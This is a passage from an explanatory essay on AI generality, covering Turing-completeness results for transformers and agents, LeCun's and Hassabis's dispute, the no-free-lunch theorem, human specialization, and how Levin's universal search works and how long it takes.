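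Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, removed the need for ever more precise numbers. Their transformer has a fixed number of parameters at a fixed precision, and only its context window grows. The window works as a queue in which each step drops the oldest token and adds a new one at the other end, so the contents of the Turing machine's tape keep circulating through it. The window only has to be about as long as the stretch of tape the machine uses, however long the machine runs. However, the transformer takes many more steps than the machine it simulates. For a computation that takes a million steps on a thousand squares of tape, it needs a window of roughly a thousand tokens but has to write something like a billion tokens.

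### A model that reads its own output

Real language models have a context window of fixed size, but Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that such a model can still be universal if it works on a string much longer than its window. In each round, the model reads a few symbols at the front of the string and adds its reply to the end. The window then moves forward by one symbol, so the model eventually reads every symbol. In a few cases the model has to add two symbols in one round, because otherwise the remaining string would never get longer and the system would have no more memory than its input takes up.

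They converted a known universal Turing machine with 15 states and 2 symbols into 2,027 rules of the form "if the first two symbols are these, add that". Then they developed a prompt to make Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 follow the rules. With random sampling switched off, the model always gives the same reply to the same input, so testing it once on each rule was enough. It got all 2,027 right, and will therefore get every step right in a computation of any length. Guarantees like this are rare for language models, and this one was possible because the model only has to look up one rule at each step, while the program it is running is in the string.

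In a follow-up, *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) cut the number of rules to 1,857 and got the same result with a version of Meta's Llama 4. They then tried untrained networks, whose weights were still random. No English prompt could work on these, so they searched for an encoding of the symbols that would make each network's arbitrary responses match the rules. The search succeeded for several network designs above a certain size. The encoding contributed to the result, but the weights stayed random throughout. They conclude that training doesn't give a language model new computing power but makes it easier to program, because people can give it instructions in ordinary language.

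Like Rule 110, an untrained network is therefore universal but can't hold a conversation or solve a crossword. Turing-completeness doesn't distinguish Llama 4 from an untrained network.

### One fixed machine or a series of larger ones

A Turing-complete system has to handle inputs of every length without anyone rebuilding it. Cui, Wei and He (2026) object in *Position* that many of the proofs don't meet this standard. The proofs by Merrill and Sabharwal and by Li and Wang both require a larger context window for longer inputs, so strictly they describe a series of transformers rather than a single one. Similarly, an engineer can design a circuit to add numbers of any given length, but no single circuit works for every length.

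If the transformer stays fixed, what the whole system can compute depends on how it handles text that no longer fits in the context window. Cui and colleagues compare several arrangements. In one, which popular coding tools offer, the model replaces older text with a summary, so its memory never grows and it has the same trouble with long strings as the 100-bit device. If the model instead adds one token at a time to the end of a long string, its memory is proportional to the length of its input. If it can read and write an external memory, the system is Turing-complete.

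They also point out that a system that can run Python programs is Turing-complete no matter what its language model does, because Python is. A coding assistant that summarizes its own history can usually save files and run code too. Such an assistant is about as universal as the laptop it runs on, but that universality comes mostly from the laptop. "Approximate Turing machine" is therefore a fair description of a language model together with the software around it. Whether it fits the model alone depends on how people use the model.

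### Expressing, finding and running a program

Hassabis said that a general architecture can *learn* anything computable. For that to be true, the architecture has to be able to express the right program, training has to find it, and the system has to run it reliably. The universality theorems establish the first condition. Under their assumptions, for any computable behavior, there is some choice of weights or some prompt that will produce it.

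These results show almost nothing about how to find the right program. Merrill and Sabharwal designed their transformers by hand, as did Li and Wang. An automated search found the prompt for Llama 4, but it used a complete answer key to check, after each attempt, which of the 1,857 rules the model had got wrong. Nobody has an answer key like that for a new scientific theory. Li and Wang remark that their transformer could instead run universal search, an algorithm that looks for the right program by trying all of them. The transformer would then find the program itself, and the question would be how long that takes.

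Hassabis doesn't seem to think universality is enough for AGI either. In January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he said that AGI might need "one or two more breakthroughs", and one of the gaps he listed was in how models learn. If today's models are already approximate Turing machines, they must be missing something other than universality.

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, training has zero probability of producing a transformer that gets arithmetic right at every length. The main conditions are that training can end at any of a continuous range of parameter values, and that the model has only a limited number of acceptable ways to write out its working. The proof covers a single transformer with ordinary attention, which spreads some weight over every token it reads, so each token has less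 influence as the input gets longer. In an input of n tokens, changing one token changes the network's output by at most a constant times (ln n)ᴸ⁻¹/n, where L is the number of layers. In arithmetic, though, changing one digit changes the answer however long the sum is.

This result doesn't contradict Li and Wang, whose idealized attention puts all its weight on the best matches instead of spreading it across the input. It is also less damaging than it sounds, because a model that added correctly up to a billion digits and then made a mistake would count as a failure. The bound is also very loose for deep networks. With 32 layers and a million tokens, (ln n)³¹/n is about 10²⁹, and it doesn't fall below 1 until the input reaches about 10⁶⁸ tokens. We can learn little about the lengths people use from theorems about every possible length, whether this one or the universality results.

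Experiments can partly answer whether language models run computations reliably. Qiao and colleagues gave three language models 1,300 arithmetic expressions containing between 1 and 30 operations. In one condition, the model gave the final answer in a single reply, with no limit on its written reasoning. In the other, it was part of an agent, a system that calls the model repeatedly and keeps a record between calls. One call chose the next operation, another carried it out, and a simple tool wrote the result back into the expression. They also prove that an agent of this general design is Turing-complete.

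The agent did better on long expressions, with a lead of 18 to 35 percentage points at 30 operations, depending on the model. It sometimes did worse on short ones, since every extra call can introduce an error. Over the whole set, the model GLM4.5-air got 73% right alone and 83% as an agent. Its mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, but failures such as cut-off replies and answers in the wrong format rose from 11 to 90.

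Outside memory therefore helps in practice as well as in theory. But the agent still failed on one expression in six, although its design is universal and any spreadsheet would have got them all right. None of the three models was among the strongest of 2026, and a better one would make fewer mistakes. We can't use the proof of universality to predict how many it would make, because the proof assumes a controller that makes none.

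### An argument that no algorithm can be AGI

Other people have used the theory of computation to reach the opposite conclusion. Mappouras and Rossides (2025), in *On the Computability of Artificial General Intelligence*, define AGI as the ability to innovate in a field in a way that unlocks previously unknown capabilities. They present a proof that no algorithm can do this, because an algorithm can only show capabilities it already contains, or combinations of them. They consider the smallest circuit that would be an AGI. Its parts are smaller, so none of them is an AGI, and therefore, supposedly, combining them can't make one.

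The same reasoning would rule out a circuit that adds. A NAND gate takes two bits and outputs 0 if both are 1, and otherwise outputs 1. It can't add. But five of them can add two one-digit binary numbers, a and b:

- The first gate takes a and b. Call its output m.
- The second takes a and m, and the third takes b and m.
- The fourth takes the outputs of the second and third, and gives the last digit of the sum.
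- The fifth takes m at both inputs, and gives the digit to carry.

If a and b are both 1, then m is 0, the second and third gates output 1, the fourth outputs 0 and the fifth outputs 1. The result is 10, which is binary for 2. Among all the circuits that add, there must be a smallest, and no part of it adds, so a whole can do what none of its parts can.

Mappouras and Rossides could reply that adding only combines what the gates already do, and they allow such combinations. But every program combines what gates do, so they would also have to allow a program that made scientific discoveries. The argument needs a way to distinguish mere combinations from real novelty, and the size of the parts doesn't provide one. The argument would also apply to brains, since individual neurons don't invent anything.

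Something close to their claim is true. A program that runs without input can't print an object and stop if the object's Kolmogorov complexity is much greater than the program's length. In that sense, an algorithm can't produce more than someone put into it. But an object can have low Kolmogorov complexity and still be unknown to everyone. A few pages of code can go through all possible proofs in order of length until they reach a proof of a given theorem, if it has one. The proof may be very long and previously unknown, but its complexity is low because the code and the theorem are enough to reproduce it. For most interesting theorems, though, the code would take far too long to reach a proof.

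## The case that no intelligence is general

In the exchange with Hassabis, LeCun used a count of functions to argue that no intelligence is general. Others who agree rely on a theorem about learning, or on the peculiar mix of things humans do well and badly.

### Counting functions

The optic nerve from one eye has about a million fibers. Suppose each fiber is either on or off, and the brain has to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether it sees a face, for every possible pattern. LeCun compared the number of ways to assign those answers with the number of assignments that a brain could compute.

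An eye with only two fibers would have 4 possible patterns. A yes-or-no function assigns an answer to each pattern, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 functions. Three fibers give 8 patterns and 256 functions, and five give 32 patterns and over 4 billion functions. A million fibers give 2^1,000,000 patterns, a number with 301,030 digits, and therefore 2^(2^1,000,000) functions. In *Yann LeCun*, a 2019 AI Podcast clip, LeCun gave the number of functions as 2^1,000,000, which is only the number of patterns.

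He assumed that the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and that recording the strength of each takes 32 bits. The total is 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, so the synapses have at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) settings, each of which computes at most one of the functions. The exponent in the number of settings has 16 digits and the exponent in the number of functions has 301,030, so the share of functions that a brain could compute is practically zero. A billion times as many synapses would add only nine digits to the smaller exponent.

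The arithmetic is right, but it applies to anything with a finite memory. A device that can be set to compute any yes-or-no function of n signals needs at least 2ⁿ bits, one to store the answer for each combination of signals. The brain in LeCun's argument has enough for 51 signals. A laptop with a one-terabyte disk has enough for only 42, yet it is still a general-purpose computer. Even if each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe stored one bit, there would be enough for only 265.

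A laptop is general because it will run any program that fits in its memory, but the count measures only the memory. A 400-terabyte photo archive has as many possible states as the brain in LeCun's argument and can't compute anything. Almost all of the 2^(2^1,000,000) functions have no program that fits, because their answers follow no pattern and describing one more or less requires writing out its whole table. For the same reason, nobody could say which of these functions they wanted. The functions people care about, like recognizing a face, are among the rare ones with much shorter programs.

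LeCun argued in the 2019 clip that people seem general to themselves only because they can't imagine tasks outside their comprehension. In a container of gas, for example, we can measure the pressure and temperature, but we don't know each molecule's position or speed, and we call the energy of all that unseen motion heat. LeCun thought it very possible that the molecules move in some strongly structured way that we are "just not wired to perceive". Missing such structure would be a real limit on human intelligence, but the count of possible functions gives no reason to believe the structure exists, since nearly all of those functions have no pattern at all.

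The count therefore rules out general intelligence only if "general" means able to compute every function with the memory one already has. Hassabis didn't mean that, since his claim assumed enough time and memory. With enough tape, a universal Turing machine can compute every one of LeCun's functions, because each is a finite table that a program can contain.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

A more serious argument concerns learning. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, every method of search or learning does equally well on average over all possible problems. If so, it seems no method can be good at problems in general.

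Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the version for search. They start with a finite set of inputs and a finite set of values. A problem is a function f that gives each input a value, and the aim might be to find an input with a high value. A search method tries an input, sees its value, and uses everything it has seen so far to choose an input it hasn't tried. After m tries it has a list d of m values. For any two methods a₁ and a₂, and any list d,

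Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that method a produces the list d on problem f, and each sum runs over every possible f. So whatever score someone gives to each list, all methods have the same average score. Someone looking for the highest point does no better on average by going uphill than by going downhill. The theorem counts only the number of different inputs tried and ignores computing time.

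For example, suppose a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of three inputs, A, B and C. There are eight such functions. If you are looking for a 1 and may try two different inputs, you fail only when both are 0, which happens for two of the eight functions. The number of failures is the same whichever input you try first, and whether or not you use its value to choose the second.

The version for learning is similar. Suppose two learners see the labels of A and B and have to predict the label of C. One predicts that C will have the same label as B, and the other predicts the opposite.

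| Labels of A, B, C | Predicts the same as B | Predicts the opposite of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | right | wrong |
| 0, 0, 1 | wrong | right |
| 0, 1, 0 | wrong | right |
| 0, 1, 1 | right | wrong |
| 1, 0, 0 | right | wrong |
| 1, 0, 1 | wrong | right |
| 1, 1, 0 | wrong | right |
| 1, 1, 1 | right | wrong |

Both learners are right four times out of eight. A cleverer learner would do no better, because any two labels for A and B leave exactly two possible functions, one with C = 0 and one with C = 1, and any prediction is right for only one of them.

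*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a larger example, where the result is harder to accept. An unknown function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns numbers in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would guess that it returns 0 for 0. But about 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and they are divided equally among the 19 possible outputs for 0. One of them returns the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19, which is 9 when x is 0. The data fit this formula as well as they fit the rule that returns x. We prefer the simpler rule because we expect rules to be simple, and that expectation is an inductive bias, an assumption we had before we saw any evidence.

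Ebtekar and colleagues show that the theorem still applies if experience taught us to expect simple rules. If every sequence of problems is equally likely, the problems someone has already solved give no information about the next one. They illustrate this with a model of evolution in which each creature in an infinite population is born with a fixed function from the 19 numbers to the 19 numbers. Each day, the creatures are given one number, and only those whose functions return the same number survive. After days with 4, 8 and 11, every survivor has passed three tests. But if the original population contained all functions equally, only one survivor in 19 will pass a fourth test with a new number, the same proportion as on the first day.

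*On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) suggests that an AI could escape the theorem by containing many algorithms and choosing among them. This wouldn't work, because choosing an algorithm is itself a learning problem, and the chooser also needs a bias.

### Why real problems are different

The usual reply is that the theorem gives every possible function the same weight. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, object that under equal weighting, a sky that has been blue for a thousand years is just as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Nearly all possible functions are as patternless as a record of coin tosses, so a method's average performance across them mostly measures how well it predicts coin tosses.

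Wolpert and Macready had already considered this reply. They agreed that real problems have structure, but argued that this is no reason to prefer one method unless someone knows the structure and builds it into the method. If we average over every possible kind of structure, all methods again perform equally well. So anyone who makes this reply has to name a particular structure that real problems share.

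Lattimore and Hutter propose giving more weight to simpler functions, meaning those with shorter programs. Their first result is that some method then beats chance. The method they use predicts 1 whenever every label so far has been 1. The function "always 1" has a very short program, so it keeps a fixed share of the weight however many inputs there are, while a function that switches to 0 near the end needs extra bits to specify where it switches. They call the result "extremely weak" because the advantage may be tiny.

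Their second result, which is more useful, concerns a method that chooses the simplest function consistent with the labels it has seen. If those labels belong to a small random sample of the inputs, the method's error rate on the rest is at most about twice the function's complexity divided by the number of labels. For a function that takes 5,000 bits to describe and a million labels, that is about 1%. The sample must be random. Suppose the inputs are the sixteen four-digit binary numbers in order, and the label is the first digit. The first eight labels are all 0, so a learner that sees only those will conclude that the label is always 0 and get the other eight wrong. The method is also incomputable, as Kolmogorov complexity is.

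Whether real problems are simple in this sense is an empirical question. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, looked for evidence by using trained neural networks to compress the labels in ordinary datasets. Even when the bits needed to store the network were counted, most of the labels took far less space than random labels would. The researchers also took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks, and turned each row into an image with one pixel per column. They gave these images to a small network of a type designed for photographs. Such networks assume that neighboring pixels are related, which was useless here, but the network still made good predictions on new rows. The researchers attribute nearly all of this success to a general preference for simple functions. Language models with random weights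 have a similar preference, as they tend to produce repetitive sequences before any training.

They also calculated how far a method's measured error rate could be from its error rate on new examples if a computer chose the method. Suppose the computer tries 100 million learning methods and keeps the one that does best on 20,000 examples set aside for the purpose. With more than 99% probability, that method's error rate on new examples will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on those 20,000. This is consistent with the theorem, because if the labels had no pattern, the computer would find, just as reliably, that none of the methods was any good. But it means that a person doesn't have to study each problem and pick a suitable method by hand, which people often think the theorem requires.

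Later work mostly agrees that learning needs a bias and that one bias can be useful for many problems. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026), a mathematical study of how neural networks find structure, says that the theorem rules out guaranteed success on all problems, but that many important problems may still have structure a network can discover from the data. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), a review of AI in physics, attributes transformers' success on text, images and physical measurements to built-in biases that happen to match the problems people care about.

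It is less clear why a preference for simplicity works. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) finds it incomplete to answer that the world is simple, because simplicity, like program length, depends on the language of description. Part of the explanation may be that people choose what to measure and how to organize it, so datasets are more orderly than the world. Ebtekar and colleagues agree that simplicity depends on the language, and note that any preference can count as a preference for simplicity in some language. They propose favoring short programs that have access to all the information the learner already has, including its programming languages. They prove that another method can do substantially better than this ideal only if its code contains extra information about the data. Their ideal is also incomputable, so it can only be a standard for learners to approach.

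The no-free-lunch theorem rules out one common idea of generality, that a sufficiently intelligent system, whether brain or machine, could start with no assumptions and learn anything it encountered. But a system with assumptions can still be very general if the same ones suit subjects as different as physics, languages and airline delays. Evidence from Goldblum and colleagues suggests that a few weak assumptions suit a wide range of problems.

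### Humans as specialists

In February 2026, LeCun and three colleagues made a less mathematical case in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that people define generality by what humans can do and then cite humans as the best example of it. In their view, evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed to survive, and we don't notice that we are poor at most other things.

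The case begins with Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Walking across a cluttered room feels easier to us than playing chess, but it is much harder for machines. If human intelligence were equally suited to every task, how hard a task feels should roughly match how much computation it requires. Instead, it seems to match how long our ancestors had been doing the task. Moravec, whom Yampolskiy quotes, pictured human competence as a landscape with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills and locomotion on the peaks, and the abilities of computers as a slowly rising flood.

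Their other main example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, who loses to programs that are not particularly difficult to write. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is good at it only by human standards.

This is true, but losing to a simple machine at one task is weak evidence against generality, because every possible mind would lose to one at some task. Suppose I choose a long random password and publish a scrambled version that nobody knows how to unscramble. A one-line program that contains the password can print it immediately. A superintelligence that has only the scrambled version would probably never find the password, but it would be odd to call it narrow for that reason.

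The Decoder quotes Hassabis conceding that Carlsen, with finite memory and limited time to choose a move, may not be strictly optimal. Hassabis's reply that humans invented chess, along with science and the 747, shifts attention from Carlsen's skill at chess to the breadth of human abilities. A chess engine can beat Carlsen but do nothing else, while Carlsen can also read a contract, cook dinner and learn a new game from its rules. Goldfeder and colleagues could answer that these are all human activities, so it isn't surprising that humans can do them.

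Better evidence would be a task with a clear pattern that some other system can learn and people can't. Yampolskiy quotes a possible example from the AI researcher François Chollet. People are fairly good at drawing a short route through all the cities on a map, but when asked for the *longest* route, they do worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest remaining city. The two tasks are almost the same mathematically, but only finding a short route resembles anything our ancestors did. Yampolskiy adds that AI systems have learned to tell from a photograph of the back of the eye whether someone smokes, and to work out passwords from the sound of typing.

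In the 2019 clip, LeCun proposed a more drastic case, in which someone cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects the million fibers in a random order that never changes. All the information would still reach the brain. LeCun is sure that the child would never see as well as other people, because the visual cortex mostly connects neurons that are close together, and neighboring points in the scene would now arrive far apart. Nobody has done this experiment, but the argument is plausible. A computer could probably undo the scrambling. Neighboring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so a program could record which fibers tend to be active together and work out which ones used to be neighbors.

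These cases involve real patterns, so they are harder to dismiss than the functions in LeCun's count. Yampolskiy defines a general agent as one that can learn anything another agent can learn, and unaided humans clearly fail that test. But people discovered all of these limits, and researchers who couldn't see the signs of smoking in an eye built a system that could. People have a far wider range with instruments and computers than without them, and it is hard to say whether we should judge them with or without those tools.

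We may also have blind spots that no one will ever find. The mathematician Richard Hamming observed that dogs can smell things we can't, and suggested that there may be "thoughts we cannot think". Goldfeder and colleagues similarly write that we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots. They may be right, but we would also feel general if we had very few blind spots, so we can't judge from the feeling how many we have.

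### Whether specialists beat generalists

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialized machines will do better than general ones, because energy, memory and training time are limited. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. Training one network on several tasks can also cause "negative transfer", in which learning one task makes the network worse at another. Their main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which achieved its results with a design and training data specific to proteins. They doubt that a system built both to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry could match it.

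The point about infinitely many tasks assumes that a general system has to prepare for all of them in advance. A laptop uses its energy to run the program somebody has opened, rather than dividing it among all possible programs. A general learner could likewise spend its effort on the tasks that come up.

The rest of the argument depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose there are ten tasks, and each requires 100 units of training, 80 of which teach skills that all ten share, such as understanding language. With a budget of 100 units, a specialist can master one task, while a generalist that spreads the last 20 units over all ten will master none. Goldfeder and colleagues have this fixed-budget case in mind. But ten specialists would need 1,000 units altogether, while one system that learned the shared skills once could master all ten tasks with 280. This saving disappears if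 the tasks share nothing, and the generalist may need more training than the specialists if the tasks interfere with each other.

Goldblum and colleagues describe how AI researchers once used a different hand-designed method for each type of data, such as one for finding topics in documents and another for detecting shapes in images. Neural networks replaced these methods, and then a single design, the transformer, took over most of the tasks. Mathematics allows a more direct comparison of specialized and general systems. In 2024, two of Google DeepMind's specialized systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2025, a version of its general-purpose model Gemini solved five of that year's six problems, working in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. Gemini had received extra training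 in mathematical reasoning, so it wasn't purely a generalist, but its broad training evidently hadn't put it at a disadvantage.

Proteins are a better case for specialized models. In a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun said that the models that work well for proteins are "really specialized", though he mentioned a hope that more generic ones will come. Text about other subjects probably teaches a network little about how a chain of amino acids folds.

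Game-playing programs show why the two sides can disagree about the same system. DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning algorithm for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and beat leading dedicated programs at all three. The algorithm was general, at least among board games, but DeepMind used it to train a separate, specialized network for each game.

Goldfeder and colleagues allow for something like this inside a single model. They count it as specialization when a large model sends each piece of text to a few of its many specialized parts. They also say that the system for proteins and laundry could match AlphaFold if it developed such parts. This makes their claim easier to defend but much less interesting. Hardly anyone who believes in AGI thinks that every part of it must work on every task, just as a general hospital doesn't need every doctor to treat every illness.

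Specialized systems often win when each system has a fixed budget and the tasks have little in common. That counts against "general" in the sense of being the best at everything with limited resources. But one system could still be good at a great many things, and even beat the specialized systems at some of them.

### General compared with what?

The word "general" usually means that something covers much more than the alternatives do, not that it covers everything. A general hospital, for example, doesn't treat every illness. Humans are general in this comparative sense because they can learn a far wider range of things than chimpanzees can. Natural selection never rewarded anyone for designing bridges, writing symphonies or landing probes on Mars, yet people have learned to do all three, and no chimpanzee has learned to do anything similar.

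None of the three arguments affects this claim. Chimpanzees also compute only a tiny share of LeCun's functions, need an inductive bias and have blind spots, so these limits can't explain why the human range is so much wider. Goldfeder and colleagues would object to the word "general" more than to the fact that humans have this wider range. They praise the human ability to adapt, but say that it works only within the range of tasks we evolved to address. That is difficult to reconcile with the Mars probes, unless the range includes everything that can be done by combining skills like planning, talking and using tools. A range that wide is most of what people mean when they call humans general.

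Chollet calls human intelligence "general" in a limited sense, which they regard as a contradiction in terms. The phrase is consistent if "general" is comparative, just as a tall child can be shorter than most adults. Their complaint is still fair, because a comparative term doesn't mark a natural stopping point. If humans are general compared with chimpanzees, another system could be general compared with humans, and the series may have no end.

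Comparing ranges is also hard when neither contains the other. Humans can learn almost everything chimpanzees can and a great deal more, so that comparison is easy. Comparing humans with bats is a little harder, because some blind people learn to find their way by listening to the echoes of their own clicks, but much less precisely than a bat does. It is harder still to compare humans with a machine that proves theorems better than any human but can't tie a shoelace. To say which range is wider, we would have to decide how much each task counts, and the comparative sense of "general" includes no rule for deciding that.

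## How Levin's universal search works

If a single method can solve every problem of some very broad kind, nobody has to decide how much each task counts. Such a method exists for all problems whose answers a program can check, whether or not it counts as general intelligence. Leonid Levin, a Soviet mathematician and student of Kolmogorov, announced it in 1973, and it is now called universal search.

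### Problems with a verifier

A verifier is a procedure that checks quickly whether a proposed answer is correct. Suppose you want a factor of 8,633 other than 1 and the number itself. Finding one by hand takes a while, but if someone suggests 89, a single division confirms it, since 89 × 97 = 8,633. Similarly, a program can check a proof in a formal language line by line, even if mathematicians needed centuries to find it, because each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, add the example of writing code that must pass a given set of tests.

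In each case, the problem is to find an input that the verifier accepts, which may not be quite what you wanted. If the verifier runs ten tests, for example, a program that only stores the ten right outputs will pass. Other problems have no quick verifier. Go has only 361 possible first moves, but nobody knows a quick way to check that a proposed one is the best.

In *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* (1956), John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, called an intellectual problem well-defined if there is a test that confirms any correct answer in a finite number of steps. A Turing machine can carry out the test by computing some function f. Solving the problem then means inverting f, or finding an input n for which f(n) equals a desired output r.

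McCarthy pointed out that one machine can solve every solvable problem of this type by trying inputs in order. The test may run forever on a wrong input, so the machine has to give each input a limited number of steps and come back to it later with more. He considered this extremely inefficient, and compared it to looking for a proof by going through all possible English essays. He suggested trying programs instead of answers, running each program on the problem's data and testing the output. He expected refinements like this to help with hard problems but slow down the start. But he had no rule for how long to run each program, and no proof of how fast the procedure would be. In a 1982 commentary, he recalled that the idea hadn't seemed promising even when he wrote the paper.

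*Universal Sequential Search Problems* (Levin, 1973) is a two-page paper published in a Soviet journal. It is mostly about six problems that are "universal", meaning that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every search problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. In the last theorem, Levin states that each search problem has an algorithm that is as fast as possible, apart from a constant factor and a modest additional term. He gave neither the algorithm nor a proof.

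The theorem nearly went unpublished. Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, recalls that Kolmogorov found optimality too abstract and wanted him to publish the universal problems instead. Levin then got into trouble with the communist authorities, and friends advised him to publish everything while he still could. Trakhtenbrot (1984), in *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms*, thinks the theorem attracted little attention because the six problems were so striking and the algorithm was missing. Mathematicians in Novosibirsk never learned what Levin's algorithm was, and one of them later published his own.

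### The algorithm

Universal search runs all possible programs on the problem at once, giving shorter ones more time, and passes their outputs to the verifier. Each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the time. A computer that can only do one thing at a time can work in phases, starting with i = 1:

1. In phase i, take every program p whose length l(p) is at most i bits.
2. Run p on the problem for 2^(i − l(p)) steps, including the steps needed to check any output.
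3. If an output passes the verifier, print it and stop.
4. If no program succeeds, go on to phase i + 1.

Each phase doubles the step limit of every program from the previous phase and adds programs that are one bit longer, which get one step each. Programs restart in every phase, so the computer doesn't have to store unfinished work. The step limits are essential because many programs never stop, and no general method can identify all of them in advance.

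Suppose there were only four programs, 0, 10, 110 and 111. Their budgets would be:

| Program | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | – | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 110 | – | – | 1 | 2 |
| 111 | – | – | 1 | 2 |
| Total steps | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |

Phase i never takes more than 2^i steps here, because the programs form a prefix-free code, in which no program is the beginning of another. This limit holds for every prefix-free code, even one with infinitely many programs. If you toss a fair coin forever and write down the results as 0s and 1s, the sequence has a probability of 2^(−l(p)) of beginning with program p. It can't begin with two different programs, since one would then be the beginning of the other, so the probabilities for all the programs add up to at most 1. In phase i, each program gets 2^i times its probability in steps, so together they get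 at most 2^i steps.

If every string of bits were a program, there would be 2^l programs of length l, and each would get 2^(i − l) steps. The programs of each length would together use 2^i steps, and phase 30 would take 30 times as long as it does with a prefix-free code.

### How long the search takes

Suppose some program p finds an answer and checks it in t steps altogether. The search will stop, at the latest, in the first phase i that gives p at least t steps. If p also ran in the phase before, that phase gave it too few, so

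2^(i − 1 − l(p)) < t, and therefore 2^i < 2 · 2^l(p) · t.

All the phases up to this one take at most 2 + 4 + … + 2^i steps, which is less than 2 · 2^i. The whole search therefore takes fewer than 4 · 2^l(p) · t steps.

For example, suppose p has 5 bits and needs 12 steps. It gets 1 step in phase 5, then 2, 4 and 8 in the next three phases, and 16 in phase 9, which is enough. The nine phases take at most 1,022 steps, which is within the formula's bound of 4 · 32 · 12 = 1,536. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives a factor of 2 instead of 4, but assumes that p's last budget is exactly t, whereas here the last budget is 16 and t is 12.

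The bound counts the steps of the programs and the verifier, but not the time needed to switch between programs. One can use the search without knowing p, its length or its running time. The bound holds for every successful program, so the one with the smallest 2^l(p) · t gives the tightest bound.

The factor 2^l(p) doesn't grow with the size of the instance, because the instance is data that the program reads. The same program can factor a 10-digit number and a 1,000-digit number. Only t increases, and it would also increase if you ran p directly.

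Suppose a 30-bit program can find and check an answer of n binary digits in n² steps. Universal search then takes at most about 4.3 billion times n² steps, however large n is. Trying the possible answers one by one could take 2^n checks. Even if each check took only one step, universal search would need fewer steps in the worst case for answers longer than 42 digits. At 100 digits, it would need at most about 4 × 10¹³ steps, while trying every answer would need about 10³⁰.

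Dividing the time by length matters a great deal in practice. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a simpler schedule from a textbook by Li and Vitányi, which puts all programs in a numbered list. Program 1 gets every second step, program 2 gets every second remaining step, and so on, in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. Program k is therefore slowed by a factor of 2^k. A 20-bit program could easily be the millionth on the list, where its factor would be 2^1,000,000 instead of 2^20. However, universal search is itself a program with a fixed number on the list, so Hutter points out that the simpler schedule is at most a constant factor slower than universal search, though that factor may be very large.

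Universal search can still be slower than a program that contains the answer, like the one-line program with the password in it. McCarthy made the same point about machines that only guess a constant. A program that prints a particular patternless 1,000-bit answer must be about 1,000 bits long, so the bound allows universal search to take around 2^1,000 times as long. This factor is constant because it depends only on the program, but it is too large for the bound to be useful in solving that instance.

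For the same reason, universal search is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem. Patternless functions dominate the theorem's average. No short program finds their solutions quickly, so universal search does no better on them than trying answers one at a time.

If a problem has no answer, the search runs forever. It would never stop looking for a factor of 8,641, which is prime. Trakhtenbrot notes that Levin's theorem gives no guarantee for such cases. If the answer's length is limited, a computer can check every possible answer while the search runs and stop if none works, but that may take exponential time.

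### Two seconds or 80 million billion years

Suppose the successful program needs 1,000 steps, including the check, and the computer runs a billion steps per second. Since 1,000 is slightly less than 2^10, a program of l bits gets enough time in phase l + 10. The search therefore ends within 2^(l + 11) steps.

| Length of the program | Longest the search can take |
|---|---|
| 20 bits | 2 seconds |
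| 30 bits | 37 minutes |
| 40 bits | 26 days |
| 50 bits | 73 years |
| 60 bits | 75,000 years |
| 100 bits | 8 × 10¹⁶ years |

The last figure is about six million times the age of the universe, and 100 bits can store only twelve characters of ordinary text. A computer a million times as fast could handle programs just 20 bits longer in the same time. Long running times are much less of a problem than long programs. If the 20-bit program needed a billion steps instead of a thousand, the search would take up to 26 days, the same as for a 40-bit program that needs a thousand steps.

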